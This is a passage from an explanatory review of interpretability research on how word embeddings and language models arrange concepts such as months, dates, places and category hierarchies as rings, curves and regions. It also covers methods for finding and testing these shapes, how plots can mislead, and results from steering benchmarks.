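Waves also explain why linear probes can recover a date. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each faster wave makes the approximation more accurate. Karkada and colleagues prove that with $r$ components, the squared error of the best probe shrinks at least as fast as $1/r$ for a single variable, such as a date, and $1/\sqrt r$ for places on a map. So a probe can predict dates or places well even if the model never learned a separate direction for time or latitude.

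The exponential fall does not quite fit Modell and colleagues' theory of distance along a curve. Their theory requires the squared distance between nearby points to grow in proportion to the square of their separation, but with an exponential fall it grows in proportion to the separation. Dividing one small step into ten would then make the path about three times as long, and the length would keep growing without limit as more points were added. An embedding with few dimensions leaves out the fastest waves, which smooths the curve and may be why both theories describe similar plots.

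### How well do real models match?

Karkada and colleagues measured $M^\star$ for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion tokens and counting pairs up to 16 words apart. They fitted the exponential to these counts and predicted the curves for months and for the years from 1700 to 2020. The predictions closely matched the shapes in Wikipedia word embeddings and in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the embeddings of the 365 dates also followed the predicted waves.

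Karkada and colleagues built a table in which the similarity between two American states depends only on the distance between them. Because the states are unevenly spaced, the table's eigenvectors have no simple formula, so the researchers calculated them numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, much as the leading components do in word embeddings, in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors.

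Some of the mismatches have clear causes. The embedding curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because many articles discuss the events of those years. Gemma 2 2B splits numbers into single digits, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar. Its first component for the states mainly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, so the researchers left it out of their comparison.

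A more serious mismatch is that recent years were much further apart than earlier ones in the GPT-2 activations that Modell and colleagues studied. If similarity depended only on the number of years between two dates, every year would take up the same length of curve, so translation symmetry is at best a rough approximation in these activations.

### Trees split from coarse to fine

For categories, Nava and Wyart measure distance by counting steps through WordNet. In Wikipedia, the average entry of $M^\star$ falls roughly exponentially with this distance. For example, "tree" appears with "plant" more often than with "organism".

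Take a small hierarchy in which organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. Suppose similarity starts at 1 and halves with each step. "Flower" then has a similarity of 1/2 to "plant", 1/4 to "tree" and 1/16 to "bird". The four largest eigenvalues of this seven-by-seven table are:

| Component | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words on the same side | 2.64 |
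| Plants against animals | 1.50 |
| Flower against tree | 0.75 |
| Bird against fish | 0.75 |

Nava and Wyart prove that the broad division comes before the finer ones in any regular tree in which similarity is positive and falls with distance. Swapping the plant branch with the animal branch leaves every distance unchanged, so some eigenvectors contrast the two branches and are zero everywhere else. The matrix for a split between tall branches contains the matrix for a split between shorter ones as a corner block, and enlarging such a matrix cannot reduce its largest eigenvalue. Splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues, so they often appear mixed together in real data.

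To test this, Nava and Wyart drew up to 5,000 trees of 15 words under each of many WordNet concepts. They compared the leading components predicted by the theory with those of word embeddings and of Gemma 2B's unembeddings. Both matched the predictions much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. However, the researchers had made the data unusually tidy by filtering out ambiguous words and simplifying WordNet so that each concept had only one parent.

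Park and colleagues had derived, from how a concept vector should steer a model, that the step from a parent concept to its child should be perpendicular to the parent. Nava and Wyart also repeated the main test of this claim, using vectors built only from the exponential formula, and got nearly the same result as with Gemma's unembeddings. The steps were close to perpendicular, but not exactly, even without noise. This weakens the case for a special mechanism for hierarchy. But the test is easy to pass, so the order of the splits supports the theory better because it is a more distinctive prediction.

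### Removing the months from each other's company

The ring of months can form even without information about how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues set every month-with-month entry of $M^\star$ to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a ring in the right order, and the inner products between them came close to the deleted values. (The researchers left "May" out when they calculated the components, because it is also a verb.)

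The explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each word $i$ has a favourite time of year $t_i$, and its frequency at time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t)=P_i\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If the time of year is the only thing linking two words, how often they appear together depends only on the gap between $t_i$ and $t_j$. Translation symmetry then extends to the whole seasonal vocabulary, and the months are only twelve of its members.

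The seasons example shows why the deletion has so little effect. Suppose each season has 25 words, including its name, and their similarities follow the same pattern of 1, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2. The two eigenvalues that produce the ring then increase from 1.2 to 30. Setting all the entries among the four names to zero cannot change any eigenvalue by more than 1.2. In the two components that form the ring, the names are only about 4 percent closer to the centre than the other words of their season.

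If the vectors had enough dimensions to fit every entry, they would fit the zeros too. With fewer dimensions, they cannot fit every entry, so they capture the broad seasonal pattern instead.

In a smaller test, Karkada and colleagues used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month-with-month entries set to zero. The ring of months reappeared in the right order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it. The researchers had chosen the seasonal words by comparing them with the month vectors, so the test shows only that ten well-chosen words can be enough.

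The paper's abstract gives the example of removing every sentence that mentions two months, but the experiment edited the table instead. Deleting the sentences would be a slightly harder test, because it would also remove some of the months' appearances with words like "ski". An earlier study did delete text this way for analogies, and the analogies survived. Korchinski and colleagues instead deleted the table entries linking the two words of each pair, such as "king" and "queen", and the accuracy for that relation fell only slightly. In their model, the deleted entries are a tiny share of the table, and the rest still contains the effect of gender on every other word.

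The same approach allows a word to belong to several shapes. Karkada and colleagues combined seasons and yes-or-no attributes in one model, where each affects co-occurrence independently. Their effects multiply, so the logarithms add, and the season and each attribute occupy perpendicular subspaces. This is one way a vector could come to be a sum of features, each in its own small subspace.

### Rings from a shortage of space

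In superposition, unrelated features spread out, which reduces interference between them. This seems to predict triangles and pentagons rather than an ordered ring of months. But *Toy Models of Superposition* also reported that correlated features sometimes merged into one, and took this as a hint of PCA-like behaviour.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, followed up this hint with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia, and trained a small network to compress this list of ones and zeros into $m$ numbers and then rebuild it. The rebuilt value for word $i$ is

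$$\text{ReLU}\Big(|w_i|^2f_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big),$$

where $f_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is in the passage, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The sum is the interference from other words. If words appeared independently, it would be noise. But a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a positive inner product between the two makes the rebuilt value for "Christmas" more accurate. For 81 percent of the test passages containing "Beatles", the network rebuilt that word better with its context than alone.

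With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a ring in this network, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lay near the months they appear with. This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Keeping every word distinct takes vectors of length about 1, so the sum of their squared lengths is about the number of words. Using the leading components of the data reduces the sum to about $m$. Prieto and colleagues found that clusters of related words were clearest when the network had few dimensions relative to the number of words, or when training penalised large weights, as it usually does for language models.

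The ring disappears when the network has enough dimensions. In an experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own axis. In the Wikipedia network, the months also became nearly perpendicular to one another as $m$ grew, but the Roman numerals stayed in order.

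This differs from the theory of $M^\star$, in which the ring remains when dimensions are added. Word2vec is trained to match the similarity between words, so the ring is part of what it has to learn. The compressing network has to recover each word separately, and it gives words similar vectors only to save space. Language models are trained on a third target, the next token. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model with that target and also finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics.

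### Inherited from text or useful for computation?

Some networks form rings and maps without any such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to take two large American cities and output the direction of one from the other, such as north-west. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities appeared together more often than any other two. The network still learned a map. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

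The network also used the map. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when the researchers kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22 percent, about the level of guessing, when they removed them. A network trained on modular addition gave similar results for its circles. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish shapes that reflect which features occur together from shapes that arise because a task needs a number, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle.

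They suggest telling the two apart by checking whether a shape matches the correlations in the data. This works when there are no correlations to match. It can't distinguish them for months in a language model, because the text has a cyclic pattern and a cyclic code also helps the model answer calendar questions. The shape itself can't distinguish them either, because waves appear whenever similarity depends only on distance, regardless of why it does.

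Other evidence suggests that different shapes have different origins. GPT-2 has a clear ring of months but does calendar arithmetic no better than chance, so the ring is probably inherited from how often months appear together in text. Character counts can't come from a table of word pairs, because no word in the text means "42 characters into this line". Claude 3.5 Haiku has to build the count from the lengths of tokens. Feucht and colleagues' rings with a period of ten, which Llama 3.1 8B uses to answer questions about months, are also hard to derive from how often months appear together.

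Word statistics are enough to produce the arrangement of word vectors, so finding it in a model is not evidence that it has a function. But a language model might also have learned the arrangement because it is useful, so Nava and Wyart's view that function does not drive it goes further than their results.

The two explanations are compatible because they can apply at different stages. Co-occurrence can explain why training places the months around a ring, while patching tests whether later layers read the month from that ring. Karkada and colleagues cite work that found language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones. A ring could therefore form early from simple correlations, and the model could later learn to calculate with it. The weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B fits this account, because it supplies the starting day for an addition that the model does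 elsewhere. The two explanations also overlap, since even the city network learned its geography from its training data, though from the answers rather than from which cities appeared together.

The proofs apply only to word embeddings. Karkada et al. and Nava & Wyart show that the predicted shapes also appear in language models, but do not derive those shapes from how a transformer learns. The theory also gives each word a single vector, whatever its context. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" on its own lies off the ring of months in every layer, as it does in word embeddings. After "The month of the year is", it moves into its place on the ring over successive layers. A fixed table of word pairs cannot explain that change, or why Llama 3.2 3B arranged dates in a circle for one question and in separate clusters for another.

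The deletion experiments have the same limitation, because they all used word embeddings. To repeat them for a language model, researchers would have to train it on text with the seasonal patterns removed but the calendar questions left in. If the ring still formed, its usefulness for answering those questions would be enough to produce it.

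## How are such shapes found, and how can a plot mislead?

To make a plot, researchers choose a layer, a set of prompts, two or three components for the axes, and whether each point is one activation or an average of many. Some of these choices can produce a convincing loop or curve from activations that have no such structure.

### How lucky is a ring in the right order?

You can start reading a ring of $n$ points anywhere and go either way round, so it has only

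$$\frac{n!}{2n}=\frac{(n-1)!}{2}$$

different orders. A single random plot therefore shows seven days in calendar order 1 time in 360, and twelve months 1 time in 19,958,400.

Researchers seldom look at only one plot. Seven centred centroids have six principal components, which make 15 pairs of axes, or 300 plots over 20 layers. If the plots were independent, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one showed the days in order by luck. The true figure is lower because neighbouring layers are similar, but a weekday ring found by trying many layers and components is still weak evidence. Testing the same model on new prompts doesn't help much, because a lucky arrangement of its centroids would still be there. It is better to fix the layer and components in advance. A ring of months is much less likely to appear by luck. With 11 components and 20 layers there are 1,100 plots, and the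 chance that at least one shows the months in order by luck is about 1 in 18,000.

A projection fitted to labels can show a ring whether or not the activations contain one. The centroids of the seven weekdays normally span six dimensions, so a linear map can send them to any seven points in a plane, including a perfect ring with the days in the wrong order. Engels and colleagues' weekday probe used five components, one fewer than an exact fit to any ring would normally require. Even with random centroids, though, such a probe would account for about five sixths of the variance in a ring of any order. Their SAE plots are better evidence for the order of the days because the projection did not use the labels.

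### Clean averages and smooth noise

Averaging can hide how much the activations overlap. Suppose the activations for each day of the week scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the means lie on a ring with neighbours 0.1 apart. With 10,000 examples per day, each average is accurate to about 0.01 in any direction, so a plot of the averages shows a clean ring. But even the best possible classifier would correctly label a single activation as Monday or Tuesday only 52 percent of the time. Plotting the individual activations, or scoring a probe on them, reveals the overlap.

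A smooth sequence can also produce waves by itself. Start at zero in a space with very many dimensions and take $n$ steps of equal length, each in a new random direction. This random walk has no planned curve. But its points are close to their neighbours in the sequence, and the principal components of such data are waves, for the same reason as with word statistics. Component $k$ of point $t$ is proportional to

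$$\cos\frac{\pi k(t-\tfrac12)}{n},$$

and for a long walk it holds about $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The first three components hold 61, 15 and 7 percent. Plotting the first against the second gives a smooth arch, and if the walk returns to its starting point, the first two components give a circle. An arch or a ripple is therefore evidence that neighbouring values have similar activations, but not that the model built a curve for some purpose.

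The usual controls don't rule this out. Shuffling the labels breaks up the sequence, so the real order looks much better than the shuffled one. Leaving out a point doesn't help either, because a linear probe fitted to the other points of an ideal random walk puts the missing point exactly halfway between its neighbours, which matches its label. Researchers also need to compare the plot with smooth random data.

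| Control | What it can rule out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Swap labels between individual examples | A projection that fits noise | Separate values with no order |
| Keep each value's examples together but change the order of the values | A method that fits any order equally well | Smoothness alone |
| Leave whole values out of the fitting | An order that came only from the labels | Smoothness alone |
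| Run the analysis on smooth random data | Waves that come from smoothness alone | A shape that the model doesn't use |

A probe fitted on sentences about Monday has already learned Monday's position, so testing it on new sentences about Monday is easy. Gurnee and Tegmark used a harder test, on countries left out of the fitting. The nonsense categories that formed simplices were also a useful control because they showed what the method returns when there is no concept to find.

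### Comparing candidate shapes

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling, the method of Tiblias and colleagues, replaces judgement by eye with a score for each candidate shape. It has four steps:

1. Choose a distance between labels. For dates on a circle, with the year running from 0 to 1, it is the straight-line distance $2\sin(\pi\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the gap by the shorter way round.
2. Convert the table of squared distances $D$ into a Gram matrix, $B=-\tfrac12HDH$, where $H$ subtracts averages. The leading eigenvectors of $B$ give ideal coordinates for each label.
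3. Fit a linear map $W$ from the activations to those coordinates, with a penalty on large weights.
4. Apply the map to held-out examples and calculate the stress,

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(|Wx_i-Wx_j|-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

Here $x_i$ is an activation and $d_{ij}$ is the ideal distance between labels $i$ and $j$. The stress is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a map that collapses everything to one point. When the team combined durations and starting dates into a flat surface in Llama 3.2 3B, the stress was 0.11 with the real labels and 0.63 with shuffled ones.

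The table gives the stress for dates at the end of the prompt in the same model, converted from the published average logarithms. One question was about who did something first, and the other was about who did it in a given season.

| Candidate | Who was first? | Which season? |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.104 | 0.0015 |
| Calendar distance around the circle | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Semicircle | 0.117 | 0.0014 |
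| Logarithmic semicircle | 0.141 | 0.0016 |
| Line | 0.157 | 0.0018 |
| Logarithmic line | 0.294 | 0.0020 |
| Equally separated clusters | 0.630 | 0.0011 |

For the first question, the result clearly rules out separate clusters, but the circle fits only slightly better than the semicircle. For the seasons, clusters fit best, but almost every shape fits nearly perfectly. Four clusters normally form a tetrahedron, and a linear map can flatten a tetrahedron into any arrangement of four points. The low scores therefore show that the model separates the seasons, but little about how it arranges them. With only two labels, warm and cold months, all the candidates that could be scored tied. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes in that case.

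The method can only choose among shapes that someone has proposed. The map can stretch some directions and discard others, so a good score means only that some linear view of the activations has that shape. Distances in the full activations may be very different.

To test whether the model uses these views, the team added random noise to the first-layer activation at the date. Noise in as few as two fitted dimensions made the answers worse, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is evidence that the subspace matters, but it doesn't test whether the shape does, because noise would also disrupt unordered labels.

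The noise did little damage for times of day because the researchers had placed it at the last token of expressions such as "19:37". That token holds the minutes, and the hour was usually enough to answer the question.

### Finding a curve without choosing its shape

Modell's Manifold Probe also needs labels, but not a list of candidate shapes. It assumes that an activation $x$ is a point $\phi(z)$ on a curve, where $z$ is a labelled quantity such as the year, plus a part that depends on everything else in the text. If that other content is independent of the year, averaging the activations for each year gives the curve shifted by a constant.

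An ordinary probe predicts the year itself. The Manifold Probe instead looks for any smooth function $f$ of the year that the activations predict well, by minimising

$$\sum_i\big(f(z_i)-w\cdot x_i-b\big)^2+\lambda_w|w|^2+\lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz .$$

The two penalties discourage large weights and sharply bending functions. Since $f=0$ would be a perfect but useless answer, $f$ must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The probe then computes further functions one at a time, each uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

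In the second stage, it finds the direction $u_k$ along which activations change with each function $f_k$. The curve is

$$\phi(z)=f_1(z)u_1+f_2(z)u_2+\dots$$

This keeps reading and writing apart: $w_k$ is for reading a function from an activation, and $u_k$ is for rebuilding the curve.

Modell tested the method on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's names of places in the United States and of songs, films and books released from 1950 to 2020. Half of the 17,381 places and 29,503 works served as the test set. The most predictable function of time was almost the year itself. The first five functions, once rotated to make them easier to interpret, roughly separated the decades, with test $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.44. Many of the first 32 functions of location picked out individual states, which again suggests that the map is partly a list of regions. The best function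 of location was more predictable than latitude or longitude.

Uncorrelated smooth functions tend to look like waves, each with more bends than the last, so the form of these functions comes partly from the method. The test scores matter more, because they show which functions the activations of new works contain. The independence assumption may fail. For instance, if the earlier works included more books and the later ones more songs, the curve for time would also contain the difference between books and songs.

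Modell then steered the model by adding 100 times $\phi(z)$ at the last token of a title, and measured the probability that it gave a release year within two years of the target. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14, fell sharply after layer 15 and disappeared by layer 20. Steering worked much better for some target years than for others. The experiment shows that positions on the curve influence the answer, but Modell did not compare this with steering along a straight line. The probe also needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models.

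### Regions instead of directions

Labels are only useful to someone who already knows which variable to look for. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activation space into regions without labels, using a statistical model called a mixture of factor analysers. In region $k$, an activation is roughly

$$x\approx\mu_k+W_kz,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, $W_k$ contains ten local directions and $z$ gives the position along them. Training starts from ordinary clusters, then adjusts the centres and directions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The researchers used 100 million activations for each of 12 models, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, at two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

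Some regions covered a single word, such as "National", with local directions for sports leagues and government bodies. Others covered a theme, such as film genres. Larger concepts were often spread over several neighbouring regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 percent with all three. A curve could therefore appear as a chain of small flat pieces, although the method does not determine how the pieces join.

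The team tested the regions on a task that changes which continent, country or language a model associates with a city. For continents in Gemma, the method scored 86 percent, compared with 72 percent for an SAE and 84 percent for the best supervised method. Using only the regions' centres worked just as well here, but in a multiple-choice task, leaving out the local directions cut the score from 80 to 39 percent. The method finds regions without labels, but the team needed labels to choose which regions to use in these tests.

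Shafran and colleagues also judged 96 percent of their decomposition interpretable, weighted by the length of its parts, against 29 percent for SAEs. The comparison is uneven because the two methods were judged differently. People looked for a common theme among neighbouring examples for the local directions, while a language model checked existing descriptions against the text for the SAEs.

### How a dictionary covers a curve

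SAEs are the usual way to find such shapes without labels. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE's dictionary entries can cover a curve. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, their plain-language account, compares the entries to the blind men in the proverb, who each touch a different part of an elephant.

- In compact capture, a small fixed group of entries spans the subspace containing the curve, and their strengths act as coordinates.
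- In shattering, each entry covers its own short stretch, and different entries are active in different places.
- In dilution, many entries cover overlapping stretches, and no small group is enough for the whole curve.

The researchers first trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The SAEs captured these shapes best with about four active entries per point. The shapes shattered when there were fewer active entries and became diluted when there were more.

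They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. With all five, rebuilding a curve took many more entries than the curve had dimensions. For temperature, one entry was active for cold weather and another for extreme heat. For years, some entries tracked the decade and others tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this could explain why steering with a single entry often works badly, since it pushes the activation off the curve.

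It could also explain why Engels and colleagues' clustering missed shapes. Entries that span a plane can be perpendicular, and entries for separate stretches of a curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group entries by when they are active. If $s_i$ is 1 when entry $i$ is active and −1 when it is not, they fit

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big),$$

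which physicists call an Ising model. The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each entry is active overall. A positive $J_{ij}$ means that two entries tend to be active together, as in compact capture, and a negative one means that they avoid each other, as in shattering. Strong values of either sign put entries in the same group.

The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found one for uncertainty in scientific measurements, which the researchers were not looking for. But their comparison of grouping methods used only three entries for each of three known concepts. They call the approach a workaround because diluted entries blur the groups. Goodfire is developing architectures meant to find curves directly.

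### Do better shapes give better control?

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ten methods on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, weekdays and years. They drew random points from the shape each method found, moved a model's activation towards those points and had the model answer ordinary prompts. A language model judged whether the answers mentioned the concept, were fluent and followed the instruction. A fourth score measured the variety of examples, so that a method could not do well on animals by producing only dogs. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, with a maximum of 2.

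The table shows averages over all the concepts. It leaves out curve fitting, which the researchers tested only on weekdays. It includes two baselines: asking for the concept in the prompt, and drawing points in every direction around the concept's average.

| Way of steering | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between centroids | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
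| Factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| PCA | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Low-rank linear probe | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Linear probe | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Local region | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| SAE entries | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Single direction (difference in means) | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Single direction (trained for steering) | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
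| Every direction around the average | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The methods from differences between centroids down to the linear probe all use a flat subspace centred on the concept's average activation. They performed better than single directions in every model and differed little from one another. Much of their advantage came from the centre, since the same subspaces did worse when they passed through zero. In the smallest model the centre alone was nearly enough, but in the others the directions clearly mattered too. The local-region method had to represent each concept with a single region, which may have lowered its performance if concepts spread over several neighbouring regions.

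For weekdays, a spline through all seven centroids scored 1.93 in Gemma 3 27B, ahead of prompting at 1.87 and the best flat subspace at 1.84. In Llama, the spline scored 1.71 and the best flat subspace scored 1.81. When some days were left out of the fitting, the spline's scores fell to 1.84 in Gemma and 1.69 in Llama.

These results leave open whether weekdays lie on a curve. The benchmark gives higher scores to sentences that mention a variety of days, but it does not measure whether a point at Thursday's position produces Thursday. A flat subspace that contains the ring can therefore score as well as the ring.

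### Across prompts and models

Tiblias and colleagues found that the same candidate usually fitted best in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and in Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. For cities, a sphere fitted slightly better than a plane, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface in all three models tested. In Llama 3.2 3B, the sphere's stress was 0.10, against 0.12 for the next-best candidate.

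The shapes were less stable across positions in a prompt. Times of day formed a circle at the token for the time, but no candidate shape fitted well at the end of the prompt. A clear shape also did not guarantee a correct answer, since all the models had well-defined shapes but only the instruction-tuned Llama models did better than chance on these questions.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied whole vocabularies instead of chosen shapes, using 23 models from six families with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the Gram matrix of the same words in each model and scored how similar the matrices were for each pair of models, with 1 meaning identical up to scale. At matching depths, most pairs scored above 0.7 for most of the network.

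Scrambling the contexts reduced this agreement considerably, and language models agreed with one another much more than with the static vectors of word2vec and GloVe. The word co-occurrence captured by those vectors therefore cannot explain all of the shared arrangement.

They also measured how about 1,000 words moved when the prompt changed from a neutral one to, for example, "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by". The words moved in different directions, with the largest component accounting for only 7 to 15 percent of the variance. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones.

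This pattern partly carried over between models. To predict how a held-out word $w$ would move in Llama, Hu and colleagues averaged the movements of other words there, with weights taken from Qwen:

$$\hat m_{\text{Llama}}(w)=\frac{\sum_j s_j\,m_{\text{Llama}}(w_j)}{\sum_j|s_j|}.$$

Here $m$ is a word's movement and $s_j$ is the cosine similarity in Qwen between the movements of $w$ and $w_j$. The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights, which were little better than chance. The predictions also worked for Mistral and Gemma models.

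This is good evidence that models share relations between words, but weaker evidence that they share particular loops or curves. A comparison of Gram matrices for about 300 words depends most on the broadest contrasts among the words, so two models could get a high similarity score even if only one arranged the months in a ring.
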